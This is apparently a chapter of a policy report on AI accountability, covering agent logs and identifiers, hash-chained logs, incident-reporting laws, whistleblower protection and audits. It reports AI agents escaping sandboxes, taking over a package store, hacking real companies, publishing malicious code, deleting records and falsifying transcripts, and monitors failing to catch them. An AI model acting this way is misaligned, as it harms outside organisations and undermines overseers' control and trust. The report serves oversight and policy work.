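These records are most useful when an investigator can follow one to the next. Suppose the storage company from the earlier example has to explain why its agent deleted the wholesaler's database. The action log shows that agent 7 deleted the files at 02:14, and the configuration record shows that agent 7 could delete backups without asking anyone. A release memo names the manager who accepted that setting. A test report from the month before shows that the agent deleted the wrong folder in 3 of 500 trials. Together, the records show that the company took a risk it knew about. But if the log had identified the agent only as "storage agent", a name shared by forty agents, the investigator could not have traced the deletion to the setting that allowed it.

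Similarly, many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for an internal store of software packages, so the credential alone could not show which agent had made a request. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new research jobs in early July, after agents had used it to take over the store.

Another weakness of configuration records is that the operator usually writes them. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over TRACE, an open specification that is meant to reduce reliance on the operator. AMD, Intel and Microsoft helped develop it. TRACE uses security features built into computer hardware to produce a signed record of the software that ran, the policies in force and the tools an agent used. Someone checking the record then relies on the hardware maker instead of the operator. This gives better proof of which program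 ran, although a genuine program can still behave badly.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these records compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the data and computing power it used. It must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and a shorter version to businesses that build on the model. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were on the market before the rules began. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

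In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that adds detail. Companies that sign it fill in a standard form for each model and keep every version for ten years after the model reaches the market. The Act sets extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations does. Signatories also keep descriptions of these models' architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta did not, but it still has to comply with the Act.

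The rules on logs apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts or medical devices.

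Six months is a short time for someone who may not know that an AI system rejected their application. The Act also does not require tamper-evident logs. It exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so the logging rules would probably not have covered the July agents even if they had been in force. The documentation duty for general-purpose models would not have filled the gap, because that documentation describes a model in general, not what each agent did with it.

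### Identifiers for agents

An investigator can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its repairs and past incidents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar identifiers for instances of AI systems, where an instance is roughly one user's session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. Each ID would contain a unique string of characters and details such as the deployer's name, test results and earlier incidents, or links to those details. If another agent started the instance, the ID could also include that agent's ID. An investigator who caught one of a thousand agents in an influence campaign could then trace it back to the agent that launched them all.

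A user account does not identify a particular agent, since one person's account can run many agents. Access tokens usually identify a user or a device, and an agent does not keep the same token from one service to another. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that would link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, whom a victim might want to sue.

An ID is useful only if other people can check it. Encryption can prevent changes to an ID in transit, and a digital signature can prevent outsiders from issuing IDs in the deployer's name. To stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the deployer would also have to bind the ID to the agent's output. Even then, the recipient has to trust that the deployer filled in the ID honestly.

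Chan and others returned to the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adding that IDs would help a service act against the particular agent causing harm. They also warned that criminals could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an attempt to put agent identity into practice. The Linux Foundation launched it as a project on 10 November 2026 with eleven supporting organisations, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity* (2026). To register an agent, a company first proves that it controls an internet domain. It then receives certificates for the agent, including one for a name made up of the domain and the software's version number, and the registration goes into a public log. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* explains that a service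 receiving a request can check that the registration exists and hasn't been revoked, and that the agent holds the right secret key. The receiving service must still decide what the agent may do.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an April draft specification that has since expired, describes a payment agent deciding whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent when a fraudster has set up a fake one under a similar domain name. ANS would not prevent the fraud by itself, because the fraudster controls the similar domain and could register an agent there. The payment agent would have to know the supplier's real domain or require an official company identifier, which the draft makes optional.

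The same draft considers a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly replaces its model. ANS requires a new registration for every software change but records only the version the company declares. The draft leaves proof of which code is actually running to future work. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) had promised much more than the draft provides, announcing that users would be able to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code was unchanged.

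For now, people from GoDaddy also hold three of the five seats on the project's steering committee. GoDaddy sells domain names and would benefit if every agent needed one. The charter requires an election within a year, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

Copying an agent makes it harder to trace actions to a single agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is the same for every agent that runs on that model. The fingerprint can therefore narrow a search but cannot identify one agent. A secret key can do so if each copy has its own. A copy without a key cannot prove any identity, while a copy that takes the original's key passes the same check as the original, and the operator can stop it only by revoking the key for both.

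A registry also doesn't cover agents whose operators never register them. Lopez imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and has money that only it controls, though nobody has documented such a case. The server company could still switch off the machine. Other services would notice that the agent had no ID, and Chan and colleagues suggest that these services could limit how many requests it makes instead of blocking it. This is harder for services that ordinary software also uses, because a visitor without an ID may not be an agent.

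Hugging Face would probably not have learned much from identifiers in July. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, and an intruder has no reason to present an ID. ANS is more likely to help in ordinary business between agents whose owners want the agents to be recognised.

### A log that exposes later changes

A company that keeps its own records can rewrite them. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function to make such changes detectable. The function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256.

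In the simplest design, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the company joins the two pieces end to end before hashing them. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. The company regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as its insurer.

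Suppose the storage company's log has three entries, and the company deposits h_3 with its insurer at 03:00. A week later, someone at the company changes the second entry to make it look as if a manager approved the deletion. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Text after the edit | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
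| 1 | 02:10 Agent 7 asks to delete the order database | 4e1b | Same | 4e1b |
| 2 | 02:12 Duty manager refuses | 9c07 | 02:12 Duty manager approves | d358 |
| 3 | 02:14 Agent 7 deletes the order database | 71fa | Same | 0b6e |

The third entry's text is the same, but its fingerprint has changed because it depends on the second entry's fingerprint. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 0b6e, while the insurer has 71fa. The company cannot hide the change by adjusting the third entry until it produces 71fa again, since that would mean finding a new text to match an existing fingerprint.

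Without the deposit, the company could change the second entry, recompute everything after it and hand over a log with no visible fault. Even with deposits, the company can still rewrite anything it has added since the last one. The auditor can tell from the final fingerprint that someone changed the log, but not where. If the insurer had all three fingerprints, the auditor could trace the change to the second entry by finding the first mismatch.

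To check one early entry in a chain against the latest fingerprint, an outsider has to go through every later entry, which could mean a million records about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each entry, hashes the resulting fingerprints two at a time, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint is left. It deposits this last fingerprint, called the root.

If the log has four entries, the company can prove that the third is in it by handing over that entry, the fourth entry's fingerprint, and the combined fingerprint of the first two. The checker hashes the third entry, combines the result with the fourth entry's fingerprint, and then combines that with the fingerprint of the first two. If the final result matches the root, the third entry is in the log.

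Each time the log doubles in length, the proof needs one more fingerprint, so the proof for a log of n entries needs about log2(n) fingerprints. That is about 20 for a million entries. For a billion, Courtney and colleagues put the figure at about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte. The ANS log works this way, and its operator can also prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

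These proofs assume that everyone sees the same root, but a dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log and show each to a different audience. To address this, the ANS draft proposes publishing the root on a public ledger that the operator does not control. The draft acknowledges that its protections fail if the organisation that registers agents colludes with the one that runs the log, and a single company may do both jobs.

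A fingerprint cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the storage company's software had recorded a false approval at 02:12, the log would have preserved it unchanged. This is a practical concern with AI agents because they may be able to interfere with their own records. METR found that about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated were falsified in places. A log also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

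The best protection against false and missing entries is a second record that someone else keeps. A bank has its own record of a payment, whatever the agent's log shows, and hardware like TRACE's can record events without relying on the agent. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection between their investigations in July because each had records of the same credentials.

### The costs of keeping records

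Agents that handle email or medical bookings produce logs full of personal information, much of it about people who never used the agent. EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it, which seems hard to reconcile with a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its fingerprint, or hash, in the log. A company can then delete the text without breaking the chain. It should add a random number to each text before hashing it, because otherwise someone could work out a short entry, such as a phone number, by trying every possibility.

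IDs raise a similar problem if they include the user's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers could show the name only to government authorities, but they acknowledge that anyone who obtains it can pass it on.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, since training records and agent logs can reveal how they build their models. Under the AI Act, the detailed documentation goes to officials, who must protect trade secrets, while the public gets only a summary of the training data. A Merkle tree also helps, because a company can use it to prove that one log entry is genuine without showing the rest. But an outsider who sees only that entry cannot tell whether the previous entry would change its meaning.

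Storage cost is a weaker excuse for not keeping logs. If a developer ran a million agents around the clock and each produced a megabyte of text an hour, six months of logs would come to about 4,400 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, a rough price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost about $90,000 a month, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Storing video or screenshots would cost far more, and so would paying people to read the logs.

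The most serious worry is that records become evidence against the company that keeps them, as OpenAI's alerts could in a negligence suit, so a cautious lawyer might tell engineers to write less down. American courts can punish a company that destroys electronic evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit, sometimes by telling the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable, but this does little about records the company never made. A legal duty to keep logs would be more effective because a missing log would itself be a violation.

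Lawmakers could also require records but limit their use. American airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders, but federal accident investigators may not release the recordings to the public, and litigants can obtain them only under strict conditions. Similar limits on agent logs might make engineers more willing to record their doubts, but would also make it harder for victims to get the evidence they need to prove negligence.

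## How failures come to light: incident reports and staff who speak up

A company can hold a full record of a failure without knowing it happened. In January 2026, a model that the AI developer Anthropic was testing for hacking ability broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for about seven months. The company disclosed the case in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. If the victim doesn't notice such a break-in either, outsiders can learn of it only from the company or someone who works there.

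### What a reporting duty consists of

A law that requires incident reports has to define the trigger, meaning the events that must be reported. It must also set a deadline, name the office that receives the reports, and specify what they must contain, who else may read them, and what the office does with them.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of its wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois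 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice specifies how quickly its signatories should report and what they should include.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | The same | A "serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights |
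| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | Under the code, also the harm, the chain of events, the response, the root cause and related near misses |
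| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Follow-up | The office reviews the report; the developer may amend it | The same | Under the code, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

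Both American laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The reporting deadlines can differ by as much as 12 days. If the Hugging Face break-in had qualified under all three sets of rules, and the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, a report would have been due by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. The EU code, which allows five days for serious cyberattacks, would have required one by 25 July. New York's reporting period can also start before the developer has reached a firm conclusion, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal inquiry.

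An incident report could include everything California's SB 53 requires in four sentences. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to demand documents or question engineers. The law also does not require developers to tell victims about an incident.

SB 53 gives the state another source of information about unreleased models. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable. New York has a similar rule, but the office there must agree to the schedule. These summaries are confidential too, and they will contain little if the developer has done little assessment.

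### Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified

SB 53's provisions on stolen model weights and loss of control don't apply, because nobody died or was hurt in the break-in. The provision on catastrophic harm also seems not to apply, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. That leaves the provision on deception, which applies if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, the deception happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

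Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through these conditions in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's later findings of falsified transcripts and an unauthorised message board make this condition much easier to meet.

The law's exception for tests probably does not apply, because it covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to test whether agents would mislead their developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states, to the contrary, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

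The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control. The law lists both as ways a catastrophe could happen, but the damage was a tiny fraction of $1 billion. A developer can reasonably argue that the attack revealed an ability without making a catastrophe more likely. A regulator could reply that several hundred agents joining an attack nobody had ordered is the kind of warning the law should cover.

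California's officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, before METR published its report, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but those contacts may not have included an SB 53 report. No public record shows that OpenAI filed one, and the law would have kept it confidential.

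New York's law was not yet in force, and its identical trigger would have raised the same dispute. The EU's position is also uncertain. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, although the Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting them. Hugging Face's losses may not amount to serious harm to property. The Act's exemption for testing before release would cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype, but not a model it was already selling in the EU.

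California's reporting requirement once covered more incidents. A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. As Arnold and Llerena point out, if a law requires reports only after mass casualties, the government mostly learns what it would have learned from the news. The provision on deception has a different problem, because a developer may have to investigate before it knows whether it must report an incident, and the state wants the report to find out what happened.

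Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and serious security failures, even if nobody is hurt. Developers could send a short notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the incident. The agency receiving the reports could adjust the rules and investigate. This would produce more reports about minor events, but a short notice takes a frontier developer very little effort.

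OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose, so it chose what to disclose and when. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report when it announced its role on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, which is the first item on California's form. OpenAI's August report provided much of the missing detail. But according to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

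### Anthropic searches its own records

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. Anthropic's disclosures show that a search can find a lot but can also easily miss problems.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped its hacking tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

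In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

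Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

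The July search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a group that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while putting together records for METR, and found the January incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others that Anthropic considered as severe or worse.

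The six runs from July amount to about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Dividing the seven runs by 481 million would not show that the risk is far smaller, since many of the added transcripts came from settings where a model had no way to reach the internet. To estimate how often models attack real systems when they can, one would need to know how many had a working connection.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually carried on with the attack. The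 September account reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July account had left out.

Outsiders could not check most of this when Anthropic published it. The company did not name the affected organisations, and it released the transcript of the PyPI attack but withheld most of the others. It also decided which records to search and what counted as severe. The search relied on Claude. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. The large search found all four known incidents again, but that is little evidence that it would find kinds of incidents nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff.

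Outside testers can also reveal failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

None of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants the law to require developers to monitor training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Developers would then have to look for such conduct, but unless lawmakers also widen the reporting trigger, a developer could find a break-in like those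 of the summer and still not have to tell the state.

### Confidential reports or public ones

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

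The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally does not impose a fine or suspension, although it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation on their record.

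NASA has collected more than two million reports, so people in aviation do use the system. This does not prove that immunity caused them to report, or that the reports made flying safer, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. The number of reports also does not measure how common a problem is, because a pilot who knows that a controller saw the mistake has a much stronger reason to file than one whose mistake went unnoticed.

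Medicine offers better evidence of how much reporting misses. When David Classen and colleagues (2011) compared ways of finding harm to patients in three American hospitals, reviewers who searched patients' records found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' own reporting systems had found four. A 2012 study by the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' systems captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff failed to report the rest partly because they misunderstood which events counted. A simple trigger for reporting and regular searches of the records may therefore matter more than promises of immunity, which don't help when staff don't realise that an event is reportable.

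Publicity can also change behaviour for the worse. In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that this led doctors to favour healthier patients for surgery, and sicker patients did worse as a result. An AI developer that must publish every embarrassing test result could similarly run easier tests. This risk is the best argument for keeping some reports confidential.

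Aviation's system would not transfer neatly to AI, however. It protects individual pilots, who often have no other safe way to admit a mistake, whereas a frontier developer is a rich company with lawyers. Aviation reports also come from so many people that removing the name usually hides who wrote one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so anyone who follows the industry could probably identify the company behind an "anonymised" account of a swarm of agents attacking a software platform. California and New York will face this problem when they write their yearly summaries. If they remove enough detail to protect the company, the summaries may be too vague for other developers to learn from.

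Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had publicly disclosed what its agents did. A confidential filing in Sacramento would not have prompted that search, and the organisations Anthropic's models had broken into might still not know about the break-ins. Rivals need this kind of information from each other to fix a shared weakness, just as TWA's pilots needed United's warning.

Aviation uses both approaches. Pilots report their mistakes in confidence, but airlines must notify federal investigators of accidents, and the investigators publish what they find. AI law could do something similar. Developers would report near misses in confidence and be protected from fines if they reported promptly. If a model broke into someone else's system, the developer would have to tell the victim at once and publish an account when doing so would no longer help other attackers. The victim should still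 be able to claim compensation from a developer that is protected from fines. The evidence from medicine also suggests that developers should have to search their records regularly, whatever the rules on publicity.

### What the law protects when staff speak up

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies and found that employees had revealed 17% of them, while the main financial regulator had uncovered 7%. Most of the employees whose names became public lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their duties change. Fraud differs from a dangerous AI model, but employees face a similar problem in both cases because the people who know most about a failure depend on the company for their income.

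In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company cancel the vested shares of departing employees who criticised it. OpenAI dropped the terms. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

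California's SB 53 protects staff who warn about some dangers, even when no law has been broken. The EU extended its general Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would set a national rule.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose work covers the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, among others | Employees and independent contractors |
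| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let foreigners obtain AI technology |
| Whom they may tell | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The employer or a public authority; the public only in certain circumstances | Federal officials, Congress or a supervisor |

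SB 53's protection is narrow but fairly strong. An employee who sues has to show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

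An engineer who happens to see an alarming log may not be a "covered employee" under SB 53 if safety is not part of the job. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency, so this engineer would mainly lack protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protection, though contractors may see as much of a failing test as employees do.

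The EU directive protects many more people, but only when they report breaches of the law, so it offers little protection to someone worried about a risk that breaks no law. It is also unlikely to help an engineer who works in San Francisco for an American employer. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator, such as METR. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed why such protection matters.

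### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, describes the letter. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

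The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account, in which OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. The company did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. He believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni reported being told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

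OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." In its full statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company added that the breach went beyond what the letter described, but did not explain how. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and said it was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. It declined to argue the case in public because it generally keeps employment matters private.

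Both sides indicate that contact with an outside group was part of the complaint against the researchers. The Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed people who said the dismissals were for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether this contact was the real reason for firing them, and no public information settles either question. The researchers cannot rebut an accusation that OpenAI has not specified, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot fairly publish about former employees.

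A lawsuit under SB 53 could bring some of that evidence out, but the researchers would have to rely on disclosures that the law covers. The law gives more protection to a warning to a manager, even one who may have ignored the problem, than to an honest answer to an investigator whom the company invited in. METR is not on the law's list of people whom an employee may tell. Warnings to OpenAI's managers could qualify if the researchers reasonably believed that the warnings revealed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a court then found that these warnings had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired the three researchers anyway.

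Companies have good reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. An evaluator may work with several competing developers, and a careless email could expose trade secrets, customers' data or a security flaw. But an evaluator depends on employees to explain which records exist and where to look. If staff have to guess which answers could get them fired, the cautious ones will say little, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed.

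Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses this by permitting employees to share confidential information with the investigators. Lawmakers could go further by adding evaluators to the list of protected recipients, if the evaluator has a duty of confidentiality and the information is relevant to its inquiry. Employees could then answer an investigator's questions without needing the company's permission.

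## How an outside audit of an AI developer works

Even when staff can talk freely to an auditor, the auditor has to decide what to ask and how to judge the answers. Financial auditors have established procedures for this, and AI auditors are beginning to borrow them. An audit examines a company's claims and practices, while an evaluation can be as narrow as giving a model questions or tasks and measuring how it responds. Most audits of AI developers will include some evaluations.

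*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such audits could work. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, works at AVERI, an institute devoted to checking AI developers, so he has an interest in the idea's success. Much of the paper describes a goal rather than current practice. When it came out in January, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user.

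### From a claim to a report

Suppose a developer claims that no model it tests for hacking ability can reach the internet without a named manager's approval. The auditor first settles what the claim means, for example that it covers every hacking test in the past six months. The auditor may also compare the company's practice with a law or an industry guideline. This is hard because existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy and set few demanding rules for its contents, so an auditor may confirm that a company follows its policy even though the policy is poor.

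Next, the auditor and the developer agree on the scope. If contractors run 60 of the developer's 400 test environments, an audit of only the other 340 could miss a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular, which left an internet connection open. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit, since a company could otherwise limit it to the parts it knows are in order.

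The auditor then needs access to network settings, approval records, logs and staff. If the company refuses a request without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its accounts.

To test the claim, the auditor could pick environments at random and try to reach the internet from inside them. Suppose ten of the 400 have an open connection. An auditor who checks 20 will miss all ten about 60% of the time. Checking 100 reduces that chance to about 5%, but takes five times as much work. Interviews can reveal problems that the settings don't show. An engineer might mention that the manager approves requests in batches on Friday afternoons without opening them. Auditors should also write down their questions and pass marks before they see any results, so that nobody can change the pass marks afterwards.

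Measuring what a model can do, or would do, is much harder than finding an open connection. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warns that evaluators are losing the ability to see how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

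These are good reasons to call the tests immature, but they affect some claims more than others. An auditor can already check whether a manager approved a test, whether anyone acted on an alarm, and whether the model on sale is the one the company assessed. For claims about a model's abilities, the auditor should report the full range of uncertainty, even if the company would rather publish a single number.

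Before publishing, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company might point out that one "open" connection led only to an internal server, and the auditor would check this and drop the finding. The company might also press for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose keeping a record of the company's objections and the auditor's replies, and sending unresolved disputes to an arbitrator. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published a review of the February version and a second review after changes, and explained in an appendix how the two differed.

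The final report sets out the scope, anything the auditor left out, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. It also recommends fixes. The company's board and senior executives receive the whole report, and regulators sometimes do too. The public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair.

Audit findings on AI go out of date quickly. A finding from February may no longer hold if the developer rebuilds its test environments in March. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor settings automatically. But nobody has agreed how large a change should cancel a finding. If every small update counts, findings about a product that changes weekly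 would lapse within a week.

### How an audit of one model can mislead

An auditor's finding can be true of the model they tested and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

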